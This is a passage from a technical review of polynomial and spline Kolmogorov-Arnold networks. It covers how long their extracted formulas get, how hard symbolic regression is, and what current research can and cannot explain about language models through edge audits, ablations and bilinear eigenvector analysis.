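This gives 221 terms for 10 inputs and 20,201 for 100. Extra hidden nodes change the coefficients but add no new kinds of term.

The same restriction prevents the network from computing $x_1x_2x_3$. A third quadratic layer makes this possible, because it can square values that already contain products of two inputs, giving products of up to four. In general, $L$ layers of degree $P$ allow products of up to $K = P^{L-1}$ inputs, and the maximum number of terms is

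$$\sum_{k=0}^{K} \binom{n}{k}\binom{K}{k}P^k$$

where $k$ is the number of different inputs in a term. For two inputs and two cubic layers, this gives the 46 terms mentioned earlier for the network that adds velocities. The table compares the limit for a KAN with quadratic edges with the limit for any polynomial of the same degree.

| Layers | Most inputs in one term | KAN, 10 inputs | Any polynomial, 10 inputs | KAN, 100 inputs | Any polynomial, 100 inputs |
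|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 21 | 66 | 201 | 5,151 |
| 2 | 2 | 221 | 1,001 | 20,201 | 4,598,126 |
| 3 | 4 | 8,361 | 43,758 | 68,033,601 | 352 billion |

Removing edges lowers these limits further. Suppose a two-layer network has 100 inputs and 20 hidden nodes, and each hidden node receives five inputs that no other hidden node receives. Only 200 pairs of inputs can then interact, and the limit falls from 20,201 terms to 1,201. If only five of the 100 inputs affect the output, the limit falls to 61 terms.

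### Expanded and nested length

The nested form grows much more slowly than the expanded form. A network of shape [100, 1, 1, 1] with quadratic edges has 102 edges and 306 coefficients, so its nested form contains about 306 numbers. Its expanded form can have the 68,033,601 terms shown in the table. A fourth layer would add only one edge and three coefficients, but it would raise the maximum number of terms to about 66 trillion. For the multiplying network, a computer could expand the formula and cancel terms to get a tighter bound, but a formula of this size is too large to expand.

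In wide, shallow networks, the expanded formula can have fewer terms than the network has coefficients. A network of shape [10, 21, 1], the shape in Kolmogorov's theorem, has 693 coefficients if its edges are quadratic, but expands to at most 221 terms. Many choices of the 693 coefficients therefore give the same polynomial.

The nested form also stays short only if each hidden value gets a name, such as $h_1$, and its own line. A network of shape [10, 5, 5, 1] has 80 edge functions. If we write the network as one line, that line contains 280 edge functions, because the formula for each hidden value appears once for every edge that leaves its node. Liu and colleagues write out the general one-line form for a KAN and call it "quite cumbersome".

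Naming the hidden values does not give them a meaning. If the inputs are a patient's age, blood pressure and cholesterol, a hidden node might hold the sum of a quadratic in each. A doctor could calculate this number but would have no medical name for it. The expanded form has no hidden values, but it spreads the effect of each input over many terms. With 100 inputs and two quadratic layers, age can appear in 400 terms, and a reader has to combine them all to see how the output changes as a patient gets older. Neither form summarizes the network unless most of its terms vanish.

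### A short formula with a hundred inputs

A large number of inputs does not rule out a short formula. Liu and colleagues give this example:

$$f(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \exp\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \sin^2 x_i\right)$$

With the summation sign, the formula has the same length for any number of inputs $n$. Without it, the length is $4n + 2$, or 402 for 100 inputs, counting every variable, constant and operation as PySR does. The formula is also easy to understand, since every input plays the same role and the output depends only on an average.

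Expanding a polynomial approximation hides this structure. In their experiments, Liu and colleagues used 100 inputs and replaced $\sin^2 x_i$ with $\sin^2(\pi x_i/2)$. A KAN of shape [100, 1, 1] with suitable cubic edges approximates the resulting function to within 0.01 for all inputs between 0 and 1. It has 404 coefficients but needs only eight distinct values, because the first 100 edges can share the same cubic. Expanding the network gives up to 4,500,451 terms. A reader could notice from the expanded form that swapping two inputs doesn't change the output, but would struggle to find the average or the exponential.

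### Many inputs and little regularity

The curse of dimensionality is that the number of parameters or amount of data needed to learn a function grows exponentially with the number of inputs. For example, a table with ten values for each input has 10 billion entries for ten inputs and $10^{100}$ for a hundred. The exponential of an average avoids this problem because it consists of functions of one variable and a single sum. Most functions of 100 inputs have no such structure, even if they are smooth.

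Liu and colleagues prove an approximation theorem in which the error shrinks at the same rate for any number of inputs, but it applies only to functions with a smooth structure of this kind. The constant in the error bound can still depend on the number of inputs, and they leave that dependence for later work. They also concede that no method can avoid the curse of dimensionality on broad classes of smooth functions.

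Ni, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, work out what this concession means for spline KANs. They consider all functions of $n$ inputs between 0 and 1 whose values and derivatives up to order $m$ never exceed 1 in size. A KAN architecture that can approximate every one of these functions to within $\epsilon$, at every point, needs at least

$$c\left(\frac{\epsilon_0}{\epsilon}\right)^{n/(4m)}$$

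parameters, for any $\epsilon$ up to the threshold $\epsilon_0$. The threshold depends only on $m$, and the constant $c$ only on the degree of the spline pieces. If $m = 1$ and $\epsilon$ is a sixteenth of the threshold, the bound is $c \cdot 2^n$, which doubles with every additional input. If $m = 4$ and $\epsilon$ is again a sixteenth of its threshold, the bound doubles only with every four additional inputs. More smoothness slows the growth but does not stop it.

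The proof places a grid of $N^n$ points in the input space and puts a small smooth bump at any selection of them. Each selection gives a function in the class, so the network must be able to approximate all $2^{N^n}$ functions. Ni and colleagues convert the KAN into an MLP whose parameter count is at most a constant times the square of the KAN's. A known theorem limits the number of points at which an MLP of a given size can produce every pattern of high and low values. The number of grid points grows exponentially with $n$, so the KAN's size must too.

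This limit concerns the hardest functions in a very broad class and doesn't show that any particular function is hard. It covers spline KANs of any depth, with joining points anywhere, but not networks with SiLU terms, multiplication nodes or polynomial edges. A similar limit seems likely for polynomial edges, because the output is a polynomial in the network's parameters, and such functions can produce only a limited number of patterns. Ni and colleagues say that these networks need a separate argument.

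They point out that MLPs benefit from structure too. In 2017, Hrushikesh Mhaskar and colleagues studied functions that combine their inputs in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until one value remains. An MLP whose connections match this arrangement needs on the order of $(n-1)\,\epsilon^{-2/m}$ units, where $m$ is the smoothness of each step. Going from 10 inputs to 100 multiplies this number by 11.

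A test on handwritten digits separates the effect of the number of inputs from the effect of regularity in the data. Ni and colleagues trained networks on 60,000 images of 784 pixels each, once with the correct labels and once with random ones. The table shows accuracy on new images for the correct labels and accuracy on the training images for the random labels. Guessing gives about 10%.

| Labels | Network | Up to 5,000 parameters | Up to 100,000 | Up to 500,000 |
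|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | ReLU MLP | 87.5% | 98.0% | 98.6% |
| Correct | Spline KAN | 54.8% | 96.0% | 97.3% |
| Random | ReLU MLP | 11.7% | 47.6% | 100.0% |
| Random | Spline KAN | 12.3% | 16.9% | 19.4% |

The images and the number of inputs were the same in both cases. With the correct labels, an MLP with up to 5,000 parameters recognised most new digits. With random labels, an MLP of that size learned almost nothing, and only much larger MLPs could memorise all the labels. The largest KANs did well on the correct labels but failed to fit the random ones.

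### When training misses the structure

A function can have a compact form that training does not find. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, accuracy improved much faster with network size for KANs than for MLPs, most clearly on the function with 100 inputs. Ni and colleagues rebuilt four of the five test functions as spline KANs from their known formulas, without training. They then converted these KANs into MLPs with cubed ReLU activations that compute exactly the same functions. The MLPs had more parameters, but the conversion shows that at least part of the accuracy difference in the original experiments came from what training found rather than from what MLPs can represent.

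Another experiment compared KANs and MLPs trained on sums of components, each of which applied one fixed curve, such as a square, to a weighted sum of $s$ inputs. When $s = 1$, each component depends on a single input, which suits a KAN. In that case, KANs had a strong advantage for the square with 16 inputs and moderate numbers of parameters. The advantage shrank sharply when each component mixed several inputs, and for the smallest networks MLPs were usually better. At the largest size tested, KANs had the lower error in every case with 16 inputs. Noorizadegan and colleagues similarly report that studies designed for a fair comparison of the two often reach contradictory conclusions.

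In one case, training failed even though the network could represent the target exactly. The target had 64 inputs and 64 sine components, and the network was an MLP with 64 sine nodes. When Ni and colleagues set the weights by hand, the mean squared error was about $2 \times 10^{-13}$. When they trained the same network from random weights on a target with $s = 1$, the error was 0.54, compared with about 1 for always predicting the average. When they supplied only the correct direction of each weighted sum and trained the rest, the error fell to 0.000009.

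### The difficulty of searching for a formula

When both forms of a network are too long, one can use symbolic regression to look for a shorter formula that fits its outputs. In *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard*, Virgolin and Pissis (2022) proved that finding the best formula is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

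The proof starts from a puzzle already known to be hard. We are given some whole numbers and must decide whether we can add them to reach a target, using each as often as we like. With 6, 10 and 15 we can reach 31, but not 29. Virgolin and Pissis turn the puzzle into symbolic regression by allowing only formulas made of additions and input variables, and by supplying a single data point, here with inputs 6, 10 and 15 and output 29. A formula with zero error exists only if the puzzle has a solution, so a fast program that always found the best formula would also solve every such puzzle quickly.

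The problem stays hard if formulas may also add constants, because a second data point, with all inputs and the output equal to zero, forces those constants to sum to zero. But the construction would fail if formulas could multiply an input by any constant, because $\tfrac{29}{6}x_1$ fits both points exactly.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Prove Symbolic Regression is NP-hard by Symbol Graph*, object that the proof uses only sums of inputs and no functions such as sines. The proof is still valid, because a general problem is at least as hard as any of its special cases, but it leaves open how hard the search is for a particular richer list of functions. Song and colleagues try to settle this question by treating each formula as a tree in a large graph of symbols and comparing the search with a known hard problem about trees in graphs. Their argument requires a way to turn every case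 of the graph problem into a symbolic regression problem, but they mostly assert this step.

Worst-case hardness is weak evidence of how hard a typical scientific dataset will be. The puzzle is easy for small numbers, since a computer can check every total up to the target, and becomes hard only when the numbers have many digits. The proof also concerns the best fit to the given data, with no penalty for length and no measure of performance on new data. It does not rule out fast methods that find a good formula most of the time. Virgolin and Pissis leave the difficulty of other versions of the problem to future work.

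The result also does not apply to fitting a fixed list of terms. If we use the 221 terms of a two-layer KAN with 10 inputs, a computer can find the best coefficients by solving a system of linear equations. Rewriting a trained polynomial network as an exact formula requires no search, although the formula may be enormous.

### Measured lengths with few inputs

Extracted formulas can be long even with two or three inputs. De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts*, measured this in concept bottleneck models. Such a model first estimates quantities that people have named, called concepts, from an image or text, and then predicts the answer from them. The concepts in one task, for example, include the angle of a pendulum in a picture, and the answer is the horizontal position of its ball:

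$$8\sin\theta + 10$$

De Santis and colleagues kept the general design and compared several ways of getting from concepts to answers. In one, they trained and pruned a KAN, then replaced its splines with named functions. In another, they trained an MLP and ran PySR on its predictions. They also tested linear formulas, MLPs, and the true formulas supplied by hand. Some tasks need several formulas, such as one for each arithmetic operation, and another network selects which one to use.

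The table shows the average total number of symbols in all of a model's formulas, followed by the model's mean absolute error. Errors are comparable only within a row. Even the true formulas have some error, because the model has to estimate the concepts.

| Task | True formulas | PySR | KAN | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential of a sine and a cosine | 10 / 0.90 | 13 / 1.02 | 114 / 0.91 | 7 / 1.13 |
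| Pendulum | 6 / 0.24 | 11 / 0.33 | 102 / 0.24 | 8 / 3.04 |
| Arithmetic with two digits | 16 / 2.67 | 12 / 2.92 | 267 / 4.47 | 32 / 2.74 |
| Word problems | 24 / 1.00 | 25 / 1.33 | 891 / 0.96 | 44 / 2.63 |

The KAN was more accurate than PySR's formulas on three of the four tasks, but its formulas were 8 to 36 times as long. For the pendulum, a single edge of the form $a\,f(bx+c)+d$, which has ten symbols, would have been enough, but the extracted formulas averaged 102 symbols.

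De Santis and colleagues attribute the length mainly to the constants that symbolic fitting adds to every edge. They also say the result depends heavily on the penalty, pruning and substitution settings. They found KANs harder to tune than PySR but do not conclude that KANs are inherently inferior. The comparison also favours PySR because PySR's search directly accounts for the number of symbols, whereas KAN training penalises only the size and spread of the edge functions.

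The paper gives two sets of lengths for the MLP formulas. In the same comparison, they have 42 symbols for the pendulum and 310 for the word problems, fewer than the KAN formulas. Elsewhere, the lengths for the same tasks are 706 and 3,592, so it is unclear whether the MLP or KAN formulas were longer.

Even simple kinds of formula become long when there are many concepts. One of the classification tasks is to identify a bird as one of 200 species from 112 yes-or-no attributes. A linear formula for each species can contain 112 weights and a constant, or up to 22,600 numbers in total. Logical rules that join attributes with "and" can be shorter, but their error on this task was close to 100%. De Santis and colleagues explain that one wrong estimate is enough to make such a rule fail. If a rule needs 100 attributes, and each estimate is independently right 98% of the time, all are right only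 13% of the time. A weighted sum changes only slightly when one attribute is wrong, and the linear models remained accurate.

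## What can be explained in language models and other large networks

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word, from the text before it. Current models are transformers, which alternate between attention blocks and feed-forward blocks. Attention blocks carry information between tokens, and feed-forward blocks transform the numbers at each token separately. The feed-forward blocks are usually MLPs, so a designer can replace them with KAN layers without changing the rest of the model. Each edge in those layers is then a curve that someone can plot and try to match to a formula.

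In *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Small Language Models*, Alves and Vicente (2026) built small language models with KAN layers. They examined a model with spline edges to see whether the learned curves are simple. They also tested several designs, one of which uses polynomials, to see whether KAN layers predict text as well as standard ones.

### An audit of every edge

The audited model has six layers, about 10 million parameters, and represents each token by 384 numbers. Each feed-forward block is a single KAN layer with 384 inputs and 384 outputs, which gives $384^2$ = 147,456 edges per block and 884,736 in total. The training data were 57,000 instructions and replies written in the character of a fish.

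Each edge function is a cubic spline with only two intervals, plus a multiple of SiLU. A program computed every curve at 200 points across the range that its spline covers, extended by 5%. This needs only the trained coefficients and no text. An activity score, also computed from the curve, then measures how much each edge does. A second score measures how far the edge function $f$ is from its best straight-line fit:

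$$\text{nonlinearity} = \frac{\lVert f - f_{\text{line}}\rVert}{\lVert f\rVert}$$

The double bars stand for the typical size over the sampled points. A straight line scores 0. Between −1 and 1, $x + 0.2x^2$ scores 0.10 and $x + 0.6x^2$ scores 0.28.

Only 0.4% of the edges had an activity of 0.01 or less, which Alves and Vicente count as inactive. The median nonlinearity was 0.28, and 87.8% of the edges scored above 0.1. For comparison, they took a standard MLP block, varied one input at a time with the others at zero, and recorded each output. These curves had a median nonlinearity of 0.27, so KAN edges are not unusually nonlinear. But KAN edges are actual parts of the network, which adds them to get its result, while the MLP's curves do not add up to the output of its block.

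The activity score also helps identify edges that the model can do without. Validation loss is the average of $-\log p$ on new text, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to the correct token. Removing the least active 30% of the edges raised this loss by 0.008, while removing a random 30% raised it by 0.198. But removing a random 30% of the hidden nodes in a comparable MLP raised its loss by only 0.011, so tolerance to such cuts is not unique to KANs. The pruned KAN still has more than 600,000 edges.

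### Simple curves from a simple basis

Alves and Vicente then tried to find a formula for each of the 50 most active edges in each layer, 300 in all. They fitted a line, a quadratic, a cubic, a sigmoid, a tanh and $x\cdot\mathrm{SiLU}(x)$ to each edge and kept the best fit, which was usually a cubic. The best fit had an $R^2$ above 0.99 for 93.3% of the edges. The figure was 92.8% for models trained on BabyLM, a corpus of about 10 million words that includes speech to children.

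A reader could take this as evidence that language models compute with simple formulas. To test this, Alves and Vicente trained the same model with a larger grid size, their term for the number of intervals in each spline. The models with larger grids trained for longer.

| Grid size | Functions available to each edge | Validation loss | Good fits among the most active edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0.288 | 97% |
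| 5 | 9 | 0.312 | 18.7% |
| 10 | 14 | 0.371 | 13.3% |
| 20 | 24 | 3.02 | 1% |

With a grid size of 2, every edge function is a weighted sum of the same six functions, five for the spline and one for SiLU. Weighted sums of the five spline functions include every cubic, so an edge can differ from a cubic in only two ways, by changing its cubic term where the two pieces meet and by adding some SiLU. A library that contains cubics will fit most such curves well whatever the model has learned. With a grid size of 5, an edge can differ from a cubic in five ways, and most of the good fits disappear.

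The model with a grid size of 20 never trained properly, so its results are not very informative. Alves and Vicente call the other three losses comparable, but the loss of 0.371 at a grid size of 10 is noticeably worse. It corresponds to a typical probability of 69% for the correct token, compared with 75% for the lowest loss, 0.288. The conclusion does not depend on that model, because most of the good fits were already gone at a grid size of 5, where the typical probability is still 73%.

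A second control used untrained models with a grid size of 2, whose edges have random coefficients. About 63% of their most active edges passed the test, and 64% in the BabyLM version. Training therefore makes the most active edges simpler, raising the pass rate by roughly 30 percentage points, but the basis alone accounts for most of the score.

Another sign of simplicity also appeared without training. In each layer of the original model, four basic shapes accounted for 99.9% of the variation among the curves, the same as in an untrained model. At a grid size of 5, the figure was 91% with or without training.

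A language model whose edges are all cubic polynomials would score 100% on the test of named functions, even with random coefficients. The score would follow from the designer's choice of edge, so it would give no information about how the model handles language.

### How well KAN layers predict text

The polynomial design in the performance tests keeps the two weight matrices of a standard feed-forward block and replaces the fixed activation function with cubics in the Chebyshev basis, so it has no separate function on each edge. The values are divided into eight groups, and all values in a group share the same coefficients. The software also applies tanh before the cubics, so the block is not a polynomial in its inputs.

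Alves and Vicente compared this design with three others, training each one ten times on BabyLM. All the models had about 13.8 million parameters. One of the other designs replaces the cubics with rational functions (ratios of polynomials). Another, SwiGLU, is a common variant of the MLP that passes one weighted sum through the SiLU curve and multiplies the result by a second weighted sum. The table gives the loss and the scores on two tests made up of sentence pairs, with one correct sentence in each pair. The score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing gives 50%.

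| Feed-forward block | Validation loss | Main test | Supplementary test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | 3.770 | 63.0% | 54.1% |
| Chebyshev cubics | 3.781 | 62.8% | 54.0% |
| Rational functions | 3.800 | 63.1% | 54.0% |
| Standard MLP | 3.820 | 62.4% | 54.4% |

The differences in loss are small but far larger than the variation between runs, but no design consistently does best on the sentence tests. On the fish corpus, the Chebyshev model tied with the standard MLP at a loss of 0.277, and SwiGLU did slightly better. So polynomials in this position do not harm a small model, but they have no clear benefit.

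Polynomial edge functions make training slower. The Chebyshev model took 1,246 seconds to train on the fish corpus, compared with 562 for the MLP, although the two need almost the same number of arithmetic operations. Standard software runs large matrix multiplications very efficiently but has no equally fast routine for the polynomials.

Alves and Vicente audited the edges of only one design, the spline KAN. Its edges were readable, but it did worse than the model that matched the MLP. Its loss on the fish corpus was 0.288, and it scored about 59% on a smaller version of the main sentence test, where the four designs in the table scored about 63%.

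The tests at 286 million parameters used only rational functions, with one run per setting. Loss was measured in bits per byte, which does not depend on how text is divided into tokens. After 2,520 training steps, the better of two rational models reached 0.890, compared with 0.846 for SwiGLU, and processed text at a little over half SwiGLU's speed. With gentler training settings, the rational model reached 0.862 after 5,040 steps, still worse than SwiGLU after 2,520. In another single run, at 125 million parameters, a model whose edge functions were tiny MLPs also did clearly worse than a standard model. These runs are too few to rule out KAN layers in larger models, and none of them used polynomials.

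### From an edge to a sentence

Even if training produced an accurate language model with a short, exact formula on every edge, those formulas would be far from enough to explain why the model continued "the film was not" with "good".

The formulas cover only the feed-forward blocks, which process one token at a time. Attention has to bring the information about "film" to the position of "not". It computes a score for each earlier token, uses a softmax to convert the scores into weights that sum to 1, and adds up the tokens' values using those weights. The scores depend on the tokens, so the weights differ between sentences. No edge formula contains this step, and no polynomial equals it because the softmax uses exponentials and a division.

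Transformers also rescale the numbers at each token to a standard size, usually before every block. For a token with only two numbers, 3 and 4, dividing both by the square root of their mean square, 3.54, gives 0.85 and 1.13. If the second number is 0 instead of 4, the divisor is 2.12 and the first number becomes 1.41. An edge that squares the rescaled first number then gives 2 instead of 0.72, although the original number was 3 both times. With 384 numbers per token, the input of every edge depends on all of them.

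The hardest obstacle is that the 384 numbers have no labels for what they represent. Number 217 may respond to several unrelated things, and a single idea may be spread over many numbers. The reader then can't interpret a term such as $0.4x_{217}^2$, even though it is exact. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, lists false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of such research. A complete set of edge plots could easily create that false confidence.

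*Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), another survey, describes TensorLens, which turns an entire transformer, including its attention, rescaling and feed-forward blocks, into one table of numbers connecting every input value to every output value. For 128 tokens of 384 numbers each, the table has about 2.4 billion entries. The entries change with the input, so each table is valid for only one text.

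The approaches in the rest of this section give up the single formula for the whole network and aim for something smaller.

### Formulas for one case or one task

A function that is complicated overall can be simple near one input. LIME, a widely used method, varies an input slightly, records the network's outputs, and fits a linear formula to them. Tan and colleagues included a version in SymTorch that replaces the linear fit with symbolic regression, so the local formula can contain products, ratios and sines. This version also uses the nearest real examples from the training data, as well as the generated variations.

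They compared the two methods on MLPs trained for eight prediction tasks on tabular data, including predicting the strength of concrete. For each of five concrete recipes, they checked the local formulas on 500 new variations. The table shows $R^2$, which is negative when a formula does worse than always predicting the average.

| Recipe | Linear formula | Formula from symbolic regression |
|---|---|---|
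| 1 | −22.9 | 0.21 |
| 2 | −13.9 | 0.62 |
| 3 | −54.8 | −0.74 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| 5 | −9.4 | 0.22 |

Symbolic regression did better than the linear method, LIME, every time, but only the fourth formula follows the network closely. LIME ran with its default settings, so its results may be worse than necessary. On house prices, three of the five symbolic formulas had a negative $R^2$, which means they did worse than always predicting the average. One of them was $1.43x_0/x_5 - 0.36x_2$, which is short enough for anyone to use.

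A local formula applies only to inputs near the one it was made for, so five recipes give five separate formulas and no rule for a sixth recipe. Tan and colleagues did not try the method on language models, where it is less clear what counts as a small variation because a word cannot change by 1%.

What they did with a language model was to narrow the task. They asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small public model, to multiply many pairs of three-digit numbers, and ran symbolic regression on its answers. For inputs $x$ and $y$ the search selected

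$$xy + \frac{y}{1.66 - 31.3\sin x}$$

For 484 times 726, the formula gives about 351,219, but the correct answer is 351,384. Tan and colleagues interpret the extra term as a systematic error of the model. It could also be the closest fit to scattered mistakes, since the sine of a three-digit number has no obvious role in multiplication. The plain formula $xy$ was also among the candidates. Under either interpretation, the formula summarises the model's answers to one type of question but doesn't show how the model arrives at them.

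Tan and colleagues also replaced parts of a language model with formulas, mainly to make it faster. Each feed-forward block in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct takes 1,536 numbers and returns 1,536. They compressed the input to 32 numbers and the output to eight, then searched for eight formulas in 32 variables. They measured the damage with perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the validation loss.

| Change to the model | Perplexity |
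|---|---|
| None | 10.79 |
| One block replaced by formulas | 11.24 |
| The same block removed | 11.36 |
| Seven blocks replaced by formulas | 17.17 |
| The same seven blocks removed | 20.05 |

When formulas replace a single block, they recover only about a fifth of what is lost by removing it. The original block does no better when it is limited to the same 32 compressed numbers, so compression causes most of the damage. These results are for the blocks whose removal hurt the model least. In the second layer, compression alone raised the perplexity by 5, and the formulas raised it by almost 2,000. Even where the formulas work, a reader learns little from them because their 32 variables are mixtures of unnamed numbers.

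### Structure without a formula

Even when a formula is too long to read, it is possible to find out which inputs matter and how they group together. *KAN 2.0* measures which inputs matter with importance scores computed backwards from the output. Each node divides its score among its incoming edges according to how much their outputs vary, and an input's importance is the total that reaches it along all paths. With 100 inputs, this gives 100 scores, while the expanded formula could have millions of terms.

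Groups of inputs show up in the slopes of the output. Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ affect the output only through some combined quantity $h$:

$$f(x_1, x_2, x_3) = g\big(h(x_1, x_2),\, x_3\big)$$

If $x_1$ and $x_2$ form a group, meaning that they affect the output only through a single quantity computed from the two of them, then the ratio of the slope in $x_1$ to the slope in $x_2$ cannot depend on $x_3$. For $(x_1^2 + x_2^2)\,e^{x_3}$ the ratio is $x_1/x_2$, so the test reveals the group even if nobody recognises the sum of squares. For $x_1 + x_2x_3$ the ratio is $1/x_3$, so $x_1$ and $x_2$ do not form a group. A program can usually check the ratio only at sample points. If the network is a polynomial, the program can check it exactly, but small training errors mean that a real group will pass only approximately.

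Someone who knows the groups can study each one separately but cannot predict the output without also knowing the functions $g$ and $h$. The demonstrations in *KAN 2.0* come from physics and involve a few named variables. In a language model, the same tests would produce groups of unnamed numbers.

### Testing edges by removing them

An importance score is a prediction of what would happen without an edge, so researchers can test it by removing the edge. Mysore (2026) does this in *Temporal Functional Circuits* for networks that forecast time series such as weather measurements. He argues that "visualizing learned splines is not the same as explaining forecasts", because a plot does not show whether the network uses the curve or what the curve responds to.

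One forecasting network adds two forecasts, one linear in features of the past values and one from a spline KAN. A gate between 0 and 1 controls how much the KAN contributes. The KAN's edges receive learned mixtures of past values, so each explanation needs the curve, the time steps that influence it, an estimate of its importance, and the change in forecast error after an intervention.

On the weather data, Mysore ranked the edges of the KAN's first layer by the difference between the highest and lowest points of each edge's curve. Removing the top 50 raised the squared error by 0.00022, or 0.15%, while removing 50 random edges had no measurable effect in 50 attempts. The layer has more than 80,000 edges, and removing any one of the top three had almost no effect. The ranking therefore identifies edges that matter, but each matters too little for a short list of them to explain the forecast.

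He also tried a more elaborate score that accounts for the data and everything that happens after the edge. On the weather data, removing the edges with the largest difference between high and low points had 20 times as much effect as removing the edges that the elaborate score ranked highest. Without the removal test, most people would probably have trusted the elaborate score.

Another intervention removes only the spline from an edge and keeps its SiLU part. Doing this to the top 20 edges on the weather data caused 41% as much damage as removing those edges completely, so the learned shape matters there. On a dataset where the network hardly used its KAN part, the figure was 6%.

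To check the link to time steps, Mysore generated a series in which each value depends on the values 3 and 12 steps earlier. His method was about six times better than chance at finding these steps. A standard method that treats the network as a whole scored somewhat better, at 0.53 compared with 0.44, but it cannot show which edge responds to which step.

These tests provide evidence about cause and effect inside the network, which a formula that only fits the outputs does not. They apply to one trained network on one set of data and do not describe the function that network computes. Mysore concedes that an edge can matter without having a meaning that people recognise.

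### Reading a quadratic layer through its eigenvectors

A quadratic polynomial in many variables has a more compact form than a list of its terms. In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) use this form to read bilinear MLPs, feed-forward blocks that are quadratic by design. A bilinear MLP is SwiGLU without the SiLU activation. Each hidden node computes two weighted sums of the inputs and multiplies them, and the outputs are weighted sums of these products.

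Every output is therefore a quadratic. For any quadratic without linear or constant terms, linear algebra provides directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$ of length 1, all at right angles to one another, and numbers $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ such that

$$\text{output} = \lambda_1(v_1\cdot x)^2 + \lambda_2(v_2\cdot x)^2 + \dots$$

The directions are called eigenvectors and the numbers eigenvalues. The product $v\cdot x$ measures how strongly the input $x$ points in the direction $v$. For the product of two inputs, the result is

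$$xy = \tfrac12\left(\frac{x+y}{\sqrt2}\right)^2 - \tfrac12\left(\frac{x-y}{\sqrt2}\right)^2$$

The trained network in *KAN 2.0* uses this identity. It belongs to an infinite family in which the hidden nodes hold $x + ay$ and $x - ay$, but the two directions are at right angles only when $a = 1$ or $a = -1$. The eigenvectors therefore resolve an ambiguity in polynomial KANs, except when two eigenvalues are equal. A computer could apply the same method to a KAN with linear edges in its first layer and quadratic edges in its second. The method handles linear and constant terms by adding an input that always equals 1.

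Pearce and colleagues first trained bilinear networks to recognise handwritten digits. In a network that represents each image by 512 numbers, the score for each digit is a quadratic with up to 131,328 terms. Each quadratic has 512 eigenvectors, but most of the eigenvalues are close to zero, and keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered the accuracy by 0.01%. An eigenvector can be drawn as an image. For the digit 5, the two most important positive eigenvectors pick out the horizontal stroke at the top in different positions, and the next two pick out the lower part.

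The images became this clear only when noise in the training data made the network less likely to memorise. Without the noise, some eigenvectors focused on stray pixels at the edge of the picture. Pearce and colleagues used such pixels to build a faint pattern that makes the network misread digits.

Pearce and colleagues also trained a bilinear network on a task with a known answer, taken from an earlier challenge to work out the hidden rule of an image classifier. The classifier answered "true" for pictures similar to one particular image of a 1 or to its negative. The bilinear network had one large eigenvalue, whose eigenvector closely resembled that image. A square suits this rule unusually well, because $(v\cdot x)^2$ is the same for $x$ and $-x$. The method would not have worked on the original classifier, which was not bilinear.

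### From digits to language

Unlike pixels, the numbers inside a language model have no visible meaning, so Pearce and colleagues used sparse autoencoders. These are additional networks that learn to express a model's internal numbers as a sum of a few directions from a long list. People then label each direction by looking at the texts in which it is active.

In a six-layer model trained on simple stories, one such feature is active at words like "not" and makes positive words such as "good" more likely to follow. It becomes active when the current word is a negation and earlier layers favour a negative word such as "bad". The feature thus behaves like a product, and its two dominant eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, are nearly equal in size and opposite in sign, as in the identity for $xy$. If only one condition holds, the squares nearly cancel.

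The two eigenvectors reproduce the feature's activity with a correlation of 0.66, or 0.76 when it is active. Pearce and colleagues say they picked this example because it was clear. In three models with up to 16 layers, two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75 for most features, counting only texts in which the feature was active. A correlation of 0.75 accounts for 56% of the variation, so two eigenvectors can still leave much of it unexplained.

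In tests by Pearce and colleagues, bilinear blocks were as accurate as SwiGLU for the same training time and marginally less accurate for the same amount of data. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), an earlier paper on the method, reports that further training can convert an existing model to bilinear blocks, so there is no need to train a new one from scratch.

The eigenvectors describe one block exactly, but someone must first choose an output to explain. In a language model, this choice depends on the autoencoder and the texts used to train it. An eigenvector may not have a single meaning. The description leaves out attention and rescaling, and it grows very quickly as blocks are added. *Weight-based Decomposition* notes that the number of first-layer eigenvectors is the number of values per token raised to the power of the number of layers, which is about $1.8 \times 10^{16}$ for 512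 values and six layers.

More recently, *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) describes transformers whose attention blocks are also built from products, which makes attention part of the polynomial. It cites several studies in which such models performed about as well as standard ones on language tasks. The full table of coefficients for a deep network is too large to write out, for the same reason that the expanded form of a deep polynomial KAN is, so the method keeps a small table for each layer and calculates properties of the whole network from these. A computer can then measure how similar two networks' functions are without anyone reading them.
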